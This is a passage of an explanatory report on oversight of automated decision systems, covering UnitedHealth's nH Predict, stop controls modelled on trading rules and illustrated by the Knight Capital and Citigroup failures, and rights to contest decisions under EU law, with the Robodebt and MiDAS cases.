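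A target like this also makes the algorithm look more accurate than it is. If staff arrange for patients to leave on the predicted day, actual stays will match nH Predict's predictions whether or not the patients have recovered. Retraining the tool on those stays would reinforce the same predictions.

The lender could create the same problem by limiting reversals. If its officers may reverse at most 3 percent of the 3,000 refusals, they can correct no more than 90 of the 150 wrong ones, however good the officers are.

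#### The company's answer and the lawsuit

UnitedHealth says nH Predict does not make coverage decisions. The company calls it a guide that helps staff tell families and care providers what help a patient may need. It says its physicians make any decision to refuse coverage, based on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan.

The families of two deceased members, Gene Lokken and Dale Tetzloff, sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota in November 2023, alleging that it used nH Predict in place of physicians' judgement. Lokken, who was 91, had broken his leg and ankle. His family says the insurer stopped paying after 19 days of therapy, and they then paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month for his care. UnitedHealth says the lawsuit has no merit.

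The complaint's best-known allegation is that nH Predict has an error rate of 90 percent, based on the reversal of more than nine in ten appealed denials. But the complaint also alleges that only about 0.2 percent of patients appeal. At those rates, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals, and nobody would know how many of the other 9,980 denials were wrong. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the true error rate may be far below 90 percent, though it could still be high enough to have harmed thousands of patients.

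In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed five of the seven claims, mostly because federal Medicare law overrides the state laws behind them. He let two continue, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. UnitedHealth's plan documents told members that its clinical staff and physicians made coverage decisions, and a court can examine whether the company kept that promise. He did not decide whether the physicians' review was real.

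A US Senate subcommittee investigation reported in 2024 that UnitedHealthcare, the group's insurance arm, had refused 10.9 percent of requests for post-hospital care in 2020 and 22.7 percent in 2022. These requests were made before the care began, so the increase does not show that nH Predict cut stays short.

### Would a physician's decision have cured the fault?

State legislators responded to cases like these by requiring a medical professional to make the decision. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, allows only a licensed physician or another competent health professional to decide whether care is medically necessary. That person must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's own medical history and circumstances. Insurers may use software in their reviews, but its output must not be based solely on data about groups of patients, and regulators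 can inspect the software. Arizona's HB 2175, in force since July 2026, requires an insurer's medical director to personally review each denial based on medical necessity, use independent medical judgement and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. Texas, Maryland and Nebraska passed laws with similar aims in 2025.

Neither the California nor the Arizona law would have helped Walter or Lokken, because both had Medicare Advantage plans, where federal law overrides most state insurance rules. In February 2024, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, the federal agency that runs Medicare, issued guidance saying that these plans may use an algorithm to predict the length of a stay but cannot end care based on that prediction alone. The plan must first reassess the patient's condition.

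Simply requiring a physician to decide would have changed little, because federal rules already required professional review and UnitedHealth says its physicians did decide. If the allegations are true, the fault arose earlier, among the case managers, who dealt with the nursing home and saw the patient's progress while their employer measured them against the algorithm's end date for the stay. A physician who receives the file only when that date arrives, with notes from a case manager who needs the stay to end, may judge honestly but on biased evidence.

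Review by physicians can also be nominal. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in 2023 that doctors at another insurer, Cigna, had used software to refuse more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account and said the process sped up payment for routine tests. A doctor who spent 1.2 seconds on a file today would breach both state laws, since nobody can consider a medical history in that time. The two laws are stronger than a signature requirement because they specify what the physician has to examine, but neither forbids an insurer from setting its case managers a target tied to the algorithm's estimate.

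The EU's Platform Work Directive, which member states had to bring into national law by 2 December 2026, makes a similar choice for platform workers and would rule out the automatic blocks for which the AP fined Uber. Its likely effect in Kraków is less clear because two humans did formally decide there, although the directive also requires that the people who oversee such systems have the competence and authority to override them. An Australian tribunal dealt with the same problem of nominal human review at Uber Eats. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, staff had removed a delivery rider without considering his side and had focused on his automated customer rating, which had fallen below 85 percent. The tribunal called this "illogical and arbitrary" and ordered the company to reactivate his account.

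A law aimed at the fault alleged at UnitedHealth would forbid employers from rewarding or punishing reviewers, or the staff who prepare their files, for how closely they follow the system. Insurers would object that they need to control costs and notice staff who let stays continue for no reason. They could do that by having a second clinician examine samples of both long and short stays.

### Signs an auditor could have seen

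Uber's written procedures called for two reviewers in fraud cases, and UnitedHealth's called for a physician. An auditor who read only those procedures would have missed the evidence of problems, which was in logs, letters and personnel documents.

At Uber, the log of rating cases should have been enough to show whether a human was deciding. If the software blocks accounts within seconds of a rating crossing the threshold, at any hour of the night, no human is involved in the decision. For the Kraków team, an auditor could have asked for ten files in which reviewers cleared a driver the software had flagged, and ten in which they spoke to the driver before deciding. A team that investigates properly can produce both in an afternoon. The auditor could also have read the deactivation notices to see whether they explained what each driver had supposedly done. A driver told only that he committed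 "fraud" cannot offer an innocent explanation, such as a closed road.

At UnitedHealth, an auditor should have first requested the case managers' performance targets, and could then have checked whether actual stays matched predicted ones too closely. Suppose that nH Predict is right on average and that individual stays vary around its estimates with a standard deviation of five days. For a case manager with 20 new patients a month, the average stay then has a standard error of 5 ÷ √20, or 1.1 days. If the estimated stay is 17 days, 1 percent of it is 0.17 days, and the average would fall that close to the estimate by chance in about one month out of eight. A case manager whose average is that close every month is almost certainly setting patients' stays to match the predictions.

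For a more direct test, the auditor could read the medical notes of 50 patients whose coverage ended within a day of the predicted date and check whether each could dress, wash and walk safely by then. In Walter's file, the notes contradicted the decision on the day the insurer made it.

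## Designing the stop control, with lessons from securities trading

An auditor who finds that contradiction can help one patient regain coverage. If the same fault ends other patients' care every day, somebody also has to stop the system, and the organisation needs to have planned how in advance. The AI Act requires that people be able to halt a high-risk system in a safe state, but it leaves nearly all the details open. Securities trading has much more detailed rules, because a faulty trading program can lose hundreds of millions of dollars within an hour.

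### What the lender has to decide in advance

The lender first has to decide how much a stop should halt. It could switch off one rule, stop automatic decisions for one group of applicants, or halt the whole system. A narrow stop lets most applicants still get a prompt answer, but it works only if the supervisor knows where the fault is, and in the first hour the supervisor usually doesn't. In that case, it is safer to stop broadly and narrow the stop later, provided the broad stop itself does little harm.

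The supervisor on duty must be able to stop automatic refusals without asking anyone, but restarting them can be slower and should require a second person's agreement. If nobody with the authority to stop them is on duty at night, the system should hold its refusals until morning.

Because the lender bought its software from a vendor, it also has to be able to stop the software without the vendor's help. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), non-binding guidance from the EU's financial markets regulator, recommends that contracts for outsourced trading algorithms let the firm suspend trading without the supplier's consent.

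A stop control can also trigger automatically. The lender's system normally refuses about 100 people a day. If it has refused 200 by noon, it could stop sending refusals until the supervisor has checked it. That would catch a sudden breakdown but not a slow fault like the missing salaries, which a person still has to notice.

Finally, the lender needs a rule for decisions the system has already made. While open applications wait in a queue, the lender has to hold all unsent refusals, including letters already with a printing company. It has to separately reopen the cases of people who already have their refusal.

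### When stopping does harm

A queue is a tolerable safe state for the lender for a few days, because applicants who are waiting can try another bank. But halting the system that calculates welfare benefits could harm more people than the fault itself if payments stop too, because every household would miss money it may need for rent, including those whose benefits were correct.

The agency should therefore treat decisions that take money away differently from decisions that pay it out. During a stop, it could hold every reduction and termination and keep paying last month's amounts. New claimants have no previous payment to continue, so they need a provisional payment or a caseworker who looks at urgent claims first. For a system that schedules home care, the safe state might be to repeat last week's visits while a nurse checks for patients who have left hospital since then.

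Some of the held terminations will have been correct, so the agency will overpay some households. It has to decide beforehand whether it will ask for that money back, and tell people if it will. Otherwise the stop leaves poor households with unexpected debts. The decision also affects whether anyone uses the stop control, since a supervisor who expects blame for overpayments will wait for more evidence.

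Some systems have no harmless default. If software sets drug doses in a hospital, either repeating yesterday's dose or withholding it can injure a patient. The hospital needs a pharmacist who can take over within minutes, and it shouldn't run the software on a ward where no one can.

### How long the lender could work by hand

Suppose the lender halts the whole system and its six reviewers take over. Together they have 720 hours a month for files, and each full assessment takes half an hour. Applications continue to arrive at 10,000 a month. Assessing one month's applications would take 5,000 hours, almost seven months of the team's time. The lender would need 42 reviewers to keep up.

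The six can decide 48 applications a day, while 333 arrive. If the lender accepts a wait of up to ten days, the queue can't exceed 480 files, and it reaches that length before the end of the second day. Narrower stops last longer:

| What the lender stops | Files a day for the officers | Daily growth of the queue | Days until the wait reaches ten days |
|---|---|---|---|
| All automatic decisions | 333 | 285 | 1.7 |
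| Automatic refusals | 100 | 52 | 9 |
| Automatic refusals of people with two or more employers (assumed to be 10 a day) | 10 | None | No limit |

Under the narrowest stop, the officers spend 150 hours a month on full assessments. That leaves 570 hours to review the other 2,700 refusals, or 12.7 minutes each instead of 14.4.

Stopping automatic refusals seems the best first step because it gives the supervisor nine days to find the cause. Approvals can continue, since a missing salary makes applicants look poorer than they are and can't cause a wrong approval. If the feed had counted some salaries twice, the lender would have to stop approvals instead. There are 233 approvals a day, so the fallback would last less than three days.

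When the time runs out, the lender can borrow staff or use a simpler policy for small loans. It can also stop accepting applications and say so, which at least lets people apply elsewhere. It should not ask officers to work faster without changing the policy, because their review would become nominal again. The officers also need income data from somewhere other than the faulty feed, or they will make the same mistakes.

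### The trading rules in the EU and the US

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016) applies to investment firms that let algorithms decide matters such as the timing, price or size of an order. Article 12 requires each firm to have "kill functionality", the ability to immediately cancel any or all unexecuted orders it has sent to trading venues. The firm must also know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is behind each order. Without that information, it can't stop one algorithm and leave the rest running. The lender has the same problem if it can't tell which rule or data source produced a refusal.

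Under Article 14, a firm needs a policy on when to use the kill functionality and a plan for the orders and positions that remain afterwards. It must be able to shut down an algorithm without creating disorderly trading conditions, which a badly managed halt can cause.

Most of the protection comes from the limits in Article 15, which apply before the stop control is needed. A firm must block orders whose price, value or volume is outside set bounds, and must cap the number of messages it sends to a venue. It must also limit how many times a strategy can repeat. Once a strategy reaches that limit, the system disables it until a designated employee turns it back on. A firm may let a blocked order through only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. The risk management function must verify the exception, and a designated person must authorise it.

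Article 16 requires real-time monitoring by the trader in charge and by an independent risk function, with alerts within five seconds of the event.

Article 9 requires the firm to assess its algorithms, governance, continuity plans and compliance with the rules every year. The risk function writes the assessment report, internal audit checks it if the firm has one, and senior management approves it. The firm must then fix any deficiencies.

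The same requirements apply in the UK. The Financial Conduct Authority's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined how ten trading firms met them and found adequate pre-trade controls at all ten. But some firms had not documented who was responsible for those controls. Some self-assessments also left out whole topics, such as outsourced IT, and an annual report is weak evidence if the firm can leave out the parts it has not examined.

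The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5, known as the Market Access Rule, in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010). The rule covers brokers and dealers with direct access to an exchange or a similar trading system, including those that let customers trade through their access. These firms must have controls reasonably designed to prevent erroneous orders and orders that exceed pre-set credit or capital thresholds. They must review the controls at least annually, and the chief executive must certify that the controls comply with the rule.

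The American rule focuses on preventing bad orders and makes a named person answerable for the controls. It does not expressly require a kill switch, which leaves firms more freedom in how they design a stop. Knight Capital had not designed one for the part of its system that failed.

### Knight Capital: 45 minutes without a stop

Knight was an American broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in listed US shares. It used a program called SMARS to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to trading venues. On 1 August 2012, a fault in SMARS cost Knight more than $460 million. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what happened. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

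SMARS still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg sent small orders until a counter showed that the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program, so Power Peg could no longer detect when an order was complete. Knight did not retest Power Peg after the change.

In July 2012 Knight installed new code, reusing the flag that had once activated Power Peg. The new code was supposed to replace the old function on all eight servers, but a technician missed one. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second technician to check.

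On the morning of the failure, an internal system sent Knight staff 97 emails between about 8:01 and the market open at 9:30. The emails mentioned SMARS and an error described as "Power Peg disabled". They were a warning, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not review them when they arrived.

When trading began, the eighth server kept sending orders after customers' orders had been filled. While processing 212 small customer orders, SMARS sent millions of orders to the market in about 45 minutes. These orders resulted in more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, covering over 397 million shares. Knight ended up with unwanted holdings of about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in 74 others. Its eventual loss averaged about $10 million per minute of trading.

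Senior staff noticed the positions at the opening. The positions were building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to any control that could block an order. Its monitoring tool showed trades only after they had happened, raised no automatic alerts and did not display the limits. It also fell behind when volumes were high. The unwanted positions grew by an average of $2.5 million a second, so an automatic block at $2 million would have stopped the orders almost at once.

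Knight's technicians looked for the cause while SMARS continued to trade. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. New orders then activated Power Peg on those servers too.

Nobody needed to know the cause of the malfunction to disconnect SMARS. Disconnecting it would have delayed customers' orders, but that was minor compared with losing $10 million a minute. The SEC found that Knight needed clear guidance for its technicians on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market, and that it had no supervisory procedures for such incidents. Without that guidance, technicians will naturally try to repair the system, since that is their job.

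One of Knight's trading groups had strategies that shut down automatically when they exceeded their profit-and-loss limits, so the firm knew how to build such a stop. But when it assessed its compliance with the Market Access Rule, it mostly listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. A useful self-assessment goes through each component that can act on the outside world and identifies what would stop it if it failed.

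SEC (2013) announced that Knight had agreed to pay $12 million in the first enforcement case under the rule. The penalty was less than 3 percent of what the firm had lost from the fault.

### Citigroup: 711 warnings in one pop-up

On 2 May 2022, a UK bank holiday, a trader at Citigroup's London broker-dealer meant to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. The trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of index units instead of the one for the dollar value. Each unit was worth $7,684.40, so this created a basket of 349 stock orders worth $444 billion, according to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024).

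The trader checked the total in a field that relied on an external data feed. The feed was unavailable, so the software used a price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000. Apart from the minus sign, this was the number the trader expected. Other fields on the screen showed the correct total.

At 08:56 a pop-up listed 711 warnings, with 18 of them visible without scrolling. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), 65 concerned hard blocks, limits that the trader could not override. The rest were soft blocks, which the trader could dismiss. The soft warning about the basket's total size was at the bottom of the list. Because of the missing data, it read only "Wave notional cannot be found" instead of giving the amount.

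The trader overrode the soft warnings without scrolling through the list. A second pop-up then showed the value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK". An algorithm set to spread the sale over the day began selling the shares in small portions.

Citigroup's controls stopped most of the basket, though at different stages:

| Stage | Stock orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
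| Basket as entered | 349 | $444 billion |
| Cancelled by hard blocks before leaving the order entry system | 58 | $248 billion |
| Not accepted by the trading system | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspended automatically after selling began | 242 | $163 billion |
| Never suspended | 42 | $24.6 billion |

The hard blocks alone stopped 56 percent of the basket's value. Even so, the algorithm sold $1.4 billion of shares in about 14 minutes, 24 times what the trader had intended to sell. Several European indices fell sharply for a few minutes. Citigroup lost $48 million.

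No one responsible for monitoring these trades alerted the trader. The team that normally watched the desk's orders was on scheduled leave, and the team covering for it did not escalate 284 alerts about unusually large orders. The covering team was busy answering clients' questions about the falling market and calling other desks to find out the cause. A third team's monitoring system filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts. That team sent an email about the incident at 09:31, 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the basket.

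The trader discovered the error at 09:07 while looking at a separate risk screen, and needed several attempts to cancel the orders, succeeding at 09:10:30. The notices contain no explanation for the failed attempts. At the average pace of selling, each minute of delay added about $100 million of unwanted sales, so a firm should know in advance how long its cancel function takes.

A hard block on the total value of a basket would have prevented the whole incident. Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had used one since May 2013, and by 2022 it was set at $4 billion. Citigroup did not introduce the block in London until eleven days after the incident.

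The FCA fined Citigroup £27.8 million and the PRA fined it £33.9 million. The firm did not dispute the FCA's findings and agreed to settle, according to FCA (2024).

### When a block is better than a warning

Reading 711 warnings at two seconds each would take about 24 minutes, longer than the incident lasted. No trader would do that, so the soft warnings gave Citigroup little protection. They also went to the trader who had made the mistake and had just seen a number that seemed to confirm the order. A warning works poorly when its reader already believes the action is correct and can dismiss it with a click.

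An automatic block is the better choice when harm builds up faster than a person can investigate and the wrong value is far outside anything the organisation would do on purpose. Citigroup's case met both conditions. The New York limit was 69 times the intended $58 million basket, so it would hardly have interfered with ordinary trades of that size. The mistaken basket was 111 times the limit.

The consequences of a mistaken block also matter. A trader can correct a blocked order and send it again. If the lender's system were blocked from refusing anyone whose declared income is much higher than the recorded income, an officer would spend half an hour on each file. A benefits agency can block terminations in the same way, but if it blocked payments automatically, a false alarm could leave a family without food.

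Warnings suit cases in which the right answer depends on facts the software doesn't have. An unusually large loan may be sound, for example, and a loan officer can check. ESMA recommends that soft blocks have lower thresholds than hard ones and that traders have to enter something, such as the order details again, before they can dismiss a soft block. At Citigroup, a box for entering the intended dollar value might have caught the error. The trader would probably have typed $58 million, and the software could have compared that with the order's value of $444 billion and rejected the order.

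Firms sometimes describe a warning as a block. A limit is not a hard block under ESMA's definition if a trader or trading desk can override it, and traders should not be able to evade a hard block by splitting an order into smaller pieces. The lender can test its own block the same way, by asking an officer to try to issue a blocked refusal.

Hard blocks can also become useless if set too loosely. One Citigroup control suspended trading in a stock once its price had moved 5 percent. In March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, staff raised the threshold to 15 percent, and nobody reviewed it until after the incident two years later. The control suspended only eight of the mistaken orders. The PRA found that traders changed a maximum value limit in another Citigroup system 985 times in about a year without the required approval.

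*Market Access Rule*, from FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, lists similar failings at American firms, including a lack of procedures to ensure that temporary limits return to their earlier values. The simplest remedy is to give every temporary change an expiry date, so that the old limit returns unless someone with authority renews the change.

Another weakness of Citigroup's hard blocks was that they cancelled individual orders and let the rest of the basket continue. When 58 of 349 orders in one basket each exceed $2 billion or 200 million shares, the whole basket is most likely wrong. Similarly, if one in six of the lender's refusal letters in a daily batch fails a basic data check, the system should hold the entire batch.

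### Rehearsing a stop

The EU trading regulation requires firms to test their continuity arrangements every year. They must also check, without affecting live trading, that their systems and controls can handle twice the highest message and trading volumes of the previous six months. The lender could apply the same volume standard. If its busiest recent day brought 500 applications, it would test whether the queue can hold 1,000 in a day without losing any.

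A test of the stop control has to follow a decision through every system that handles it. The PRA criticised Citigroup for testing its algorithms one system at a time and never following trades across several. At the lender, a stop button may work in the credit system while the printing company keeps sending out yesterday's refusal letters. The lender can check for this by adding invented applicants to the batch, stopping the system, and seeing whether any of their letters arrive.

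The organisation should run at least one rehearsal when the usual supervisor is on holiday, since Citigroup's monitoring failed while another team was covering. The deputy should receive a plausible report of a fault, without being told the cause, and decide whether to stop the system. The EU regulation similarly requires firms to test whether staff with the authority to act can reach each other in an emergency, including outside trading hours.

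The lender should separately measure the time from the report to the decision to stop and the time from that decision until the last refusal goes out. A long delay before the decision probably means the supervisor lacks clear authority or guidance, while a long delay after it means there is a technical fault. The lender should also count the refusals that go out after the decision. If the system sends the day's 100 refusals in one batch at six o'clock, a stop that takes effect at 5:55 holds all of them and one that takes effect at 6:05 holds none.

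The fallback needs a separate test, because the estimate of nine days depends on officers taking half an hour per file. Officers who normally review refusals may be slower when they assess an application from the beginning. If they need 40 minutes, the team can decide only 36 files a day. The wait would then reach ten days after less than six days of stopped refusals, and the lender needs to know that before it promises applicants anything. The test can also include planted files to check whether the officers' decisions are accurate.

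A rehearsal also includes restarting the system. In October 2011, ten months before the SMARS failure, Knight ran a weekend disaster recovery test with test data. One of its trading desks kept using the test data by mistake on Monday morning, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight then changed the system involved and added a check of the test data to its recovery checklist, but did not ask whether its other systems could send erroneous orders.

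Before the lender restarts the system, it should confirm that the invented applicants are gone, that every real application is still in the queue exactly once, and that the system won't automatically send the refusals it was holding. For the first day, the lender could let the system decide only a small share of applications while officers compare the results with their own decisions.

The lender should also count real stops that turned out to be unnecessary, without aiming for zero. Two unnecessary half-day stops a year would delay about 100 refusals, 95 of them correct, by half a day each. A supervisor who always waits one more day for proof will avoid these stops but let five more wrong refusals go out each time the fault is real.

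## Letting affected people contest a decision

Stopping the system prevents new wrong refusals, but someone who has already been refused a loan must contest the decision herself. She has to find out that software made the decision, understand why, reach a person who can change it, and get an answer while the loan is still useful to her. EU law covers most of these steps, but the rules are spread across several laws. Even where a procedure exists, it can protect almost nobody, as happened with public benefits in Australia, Michigan and the Netherlands.

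### Reasons that a person can use

*Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) quotes the legal scholar Margot Kaminski, who calls the right to be heard under Article 22(3) of the GDPR a version of "algorithmic due process". But Article 22 does not mention giving reasons for a decision. Only recital 71 refers to an explanation, and recitals are not binding, so scholars argued for years over whether people had a right to one.

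The Court of Justice ruled on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a woman, referred to as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had automatically assessed her as a poor risk. The agency told her little more than that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and the information it sent her even suggested that her credit standing was very good. The full judgment is on BAILII, a free case-law database.

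The Court found a right to an explanation in Article 15(1)(h), which gives people access to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. It argued that nobody can properly contest a decision without knowing the reasons for it. A company must therefore explain, in a concise and intelligible form, the procedure and principles it "actually applied" to the person's data. Neither a formula nor a description of every step in the calculation meets that standard. In a case like CK's, it may be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.

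For the applicant with two jobs, the lender could write that it recorded a monthly income of €1,300 and would have granted the loan at €2,100. If her payslips add up to €2,600, she can see the mistake. But if the lender wrote, just as truthfully, only that it would have granted a smaller loan, she would have no reason to suspect the income record. The letter should therefore list the main data the system used and their values. The Court treated the right to check those data as a separate part of Article 15, so an applicant might otherwise have to make a second request to see them.

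Dun & Bradstreet had argued that its method was a trade secret. The Court ruled that a company that makes this argument must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. National law cannot simply exclude access whenever a trade secret is involved, as the Austrian rule normally did.

CK's case also shows how long it can take to enforce a right to reasons when a company resists. An Austrian court decided in October 2019 that the agency owed her a better explanation. The agency sent nothing more, and the City Council of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcement, declined to act. The Court of Justice ruled more than five years later, and the case then had to go back to Vienna. Lenders can spare applicants this delay by putting proper reasons in the refusal letter.

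### When a person made the final decision

The explanation in *Dun & Bradstreet* is available for solely automated decisions. Article 86 of the AI Act covers some other decisions. If a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, the affected person can ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right does not cover critical infrastructure systems, and AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* confirms that the right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

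Article 86 would therefore add little for an applicant whom the lender's software refused automatically, but it could help someone whose refusal a loan officer had signed. It would also help a benefits claimant whose caseworker relied on a risk score. However, it entitles people only to an explanation, sets no deadline for giving one, and does not require the deployer to reconsider the decision.

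It is also uncertain whether the right has any effect yet. The July 2026 amendment did not postpone Article 86, and Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* notes that obligations the amendment does not address keep their original dates, which for Article 86 would be 2 August 2026. But the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk start only in December 2027, the same difficulty that affects incident reports under Article 73. A deployer that already writes explanations for the GDPR risks little by answering these requests now.

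### Reaching a person who can change the result

The Platform Work Directive has the most complete procedure of the four EU laws. It covers work done through digital labour platforms, such as food delivery. It applies to decisions that software makes or supports, so it still applies when an employee signs off on the decision.

Under Article 10(5), in EUR-Lex's text of the directive, a human being must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. Article 11 then sets out what the worker can expect:

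1. The platform gives written reasons no later than the day the suspension takes effect.
2. It names a contact person with whom the worker can discuss the facts, and who has the competence, training and authority for the job.
3. If the worker requests a review, it sends a precise and substantiated written reply within two weeks.
4. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, it corrects the decision, or pays compensation where correction is impossible. It must also take steps to avoid such decisions in future, if appropriate by changing the system or ceasing to use it.

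The deadline for the correction is badly drafted. It is two weeks from "the adoption of the decision", which, read literally, means the suspension. If a platform wrongly suspends a courier on 1 March and she requests a review on 10 March, the platform has until 24 March to reply, but it should have reinstated her by 15 March. The legislators may have meant two weeks from the outcome of the review. To be safe on either reading, a platform should examine suspensions within days, without waiting for a complaint.

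Article 11 excludes workers who count as "business users" under an earlier EU regulation on online intermediation, broadly those who offer services to consumers as a business. These workers have a separate complaint procedure under that regulation, and a human must still decide on any suspension.

Workers may hesitate to complain to a company that assigns their next job. The directive prohibits retaliation. If a worker presents facts suggesting that the platform ended her contract in retaliation, the platform generally has to prove that it had another reason. Her representatives can also request a review on her behalf where national law allows it.

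The Digital Services Act, the EU law on online platforms and other intermediaries, requires less. Platforms above a certain size must accept complaints for at least six months after they remove a user's content or suspend an account. Under Article 20(6), qualified staff must supervise the decisions on these complaints, and the platform may not decide them by automated means alone. This wording could allow one employee to supervise software that drafts thousands of replies a day. A seller who has lost her shop account could easily get only a nominal review.

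None of these laws clearly says that the second reviewer must be a different person from the first. At the lender, any loan officer can review an automatic refusal afresh. But if an officer has already confirmed the refusal, the lender should give the file to a colleague who does not see the first officer's conclusion.

### The meantime, and the deadline

A request for review does not suspend the decision under any of these rules. A courier who normally earns €80 a day, five days a week, loses €800 while she waits two weeks for a reply, even if the platform then admits its mistake. Article 18 of the GDPR lets people who dispute the accuracy of their personal data restrict its use while the company checks it, but this does not reopen an account or grant a loan.

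The organisation has to decide for itself what happens while a decision is under review. It should leave the person in her previous position if it can do so without much risk. A platform can let a courier with low ratings keep working during the review. If a customer has accused a courier of assault, the platform may have to suspend him immediately, and should then examine the case within a day or two. A benefits agency can continue payments until it has answered the challenge. A loan applicant has no previous position to restore, but the lender can at least hold the interest rate it offered on the day she applied.

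The time limits differ considerably:

| Rule | What the organisation must provide | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22(3) | Explanation and human intervention, on request | One month, or up to three for complex or numerous requests |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Explanation, on request | None specified |
| Digital Services Act, Article 20 | Reasoned decision on a complaint | "Timely", with no number of days |
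| Platform Work Directive, Article 11 | Written reply to a request for review | Two weeks |

The lender can meet a deadline only if it has enough reviewers. Suppose that 300 refused applicants ask for a review each month, and that the lender assigns one officer who has 120 hours a month to review their files. If each review takes half an hour, the officer finishes 240 a month. The backlog grows by 60 a month, so a new request waits two weeks after two months and a full month after four. The lender would then be breaking the GDPR's normal time limit.

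A lender can test the whole appeal process by having an employee contest an invented refusal every few weeks, using only the refusal letter. The test should record how long the employee takes to reach someone, whether that person can see the file, and whether a reversal leads to a loan offer.

### A missed deadline in most member states

A directive takes effect mainly through national law, and most EU states have not passed the laws that this one requires. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline of 2 December 2026, according to 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026), a Hungarian report on an EUobserver survey. Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had partly complied. Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) reports that eight states, including Germany, had not published a draft by late November.

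Individuals cannot normally enforce a directive against a private company if their country has not transposed it into national law, so a courier in Germany cannot rely on the directive to demand a reply within two weeks. German courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, and she might be able to claim damages from the state. Her GDPR rights still apply, but they cover decisions made solely by automated means and give the platform more time to reply.

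The European Commission can bring infringement proceedings, but these take years. According to Human Rights Watch, the Court of Justice fined Germany €34 million in 2025 for its delay in implementing an earlier directive, on whistleblowers. A platform that operates across the EU already needs the two-week procedure for Italy, so introducing it everywhere now would be sensible.

### Robodebt: the debt stood unless the recipient disproved it

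Public benefits decisions are harder to contest because the agency usually has far more information and power than the claimant. Article 22(3) of the GDPR also does not automatically apply to them. When a statute authorises an automated decision, it must contain suitable safeguards, so the claimant's protections depend largely on national administrative law.

Australia's Robodebt scheme compared the income welfare recipients reported with annual figures from the tax office. If the two differed and the recipient did not supply other evidence, the system spread the annual income evenly over 26 fortnights, even though the benefit depended on what the person actually earned in each fortnight.

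A hypothetical student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then earns nothing and claims benefits for the other half. Her annual income is A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight. Based on that average, she appears to have failed to report A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights she was on benefits, although she reported her income correctly every time.

A recipient needed payslips that could be several years old to disprove the debt. The procedure put this burden on her even though the law required the government to prove that she owed the money. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found in 2017 that the first letters had left out the telephone number of the helpline set up for these cases. A recipient who could not find her payslips, or the right person to call, ended up with a debt based on her average income.

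The government had several warnings. In 2023 the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found that lawyers at the Department of Social Services had advised in late 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging did not fit the legislation. In 2018 an outside law firm reached a similar view in a draft, but the department never had it finalised.

Appeals did not stop the scheme either. From March 2017, members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal ruled that averaged income alone could not prove a debt. The government did not appeal against these rulings or apply them to other recipients. The tribunal did not routinely publish decisions at that level, so most people with the same kind of debt could not find out that anyone had won. Each successful appeal cancelled only one debt, and averaging continued until November 2019.

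Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court of Australia, approving a class action settlement in 2021, said the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. It had collected about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them.

The EU's AI Act would not necessarily have prevented this. Software that divides a year's income by 26 is doing a fixed calculation and probably isn't an AI system, so Article 86 would not apply. The GDPR would apply, because its Article 22 covers any automated processing. From 2016 the online system calculated and raised debts automatically when recipients did not supply other evidence, so those recipients would have had a strong case that the decisions were solely automated.

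### MiDAS: silence counted as fraud

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced its MiDAS system in October 2013. For nearly two years, it could issue a fraud finding without anyone reading the file. The agency later reviewed 22,427 of these automatic findings and concluded that 20,965 (93 percent) did not involve fraud. Some of those claimants may still have been overpaid, since an innocent mistake can also cause an overpayment. But a fraud finding carried a penalty of up to four times the overpayment, in addition to repayment.

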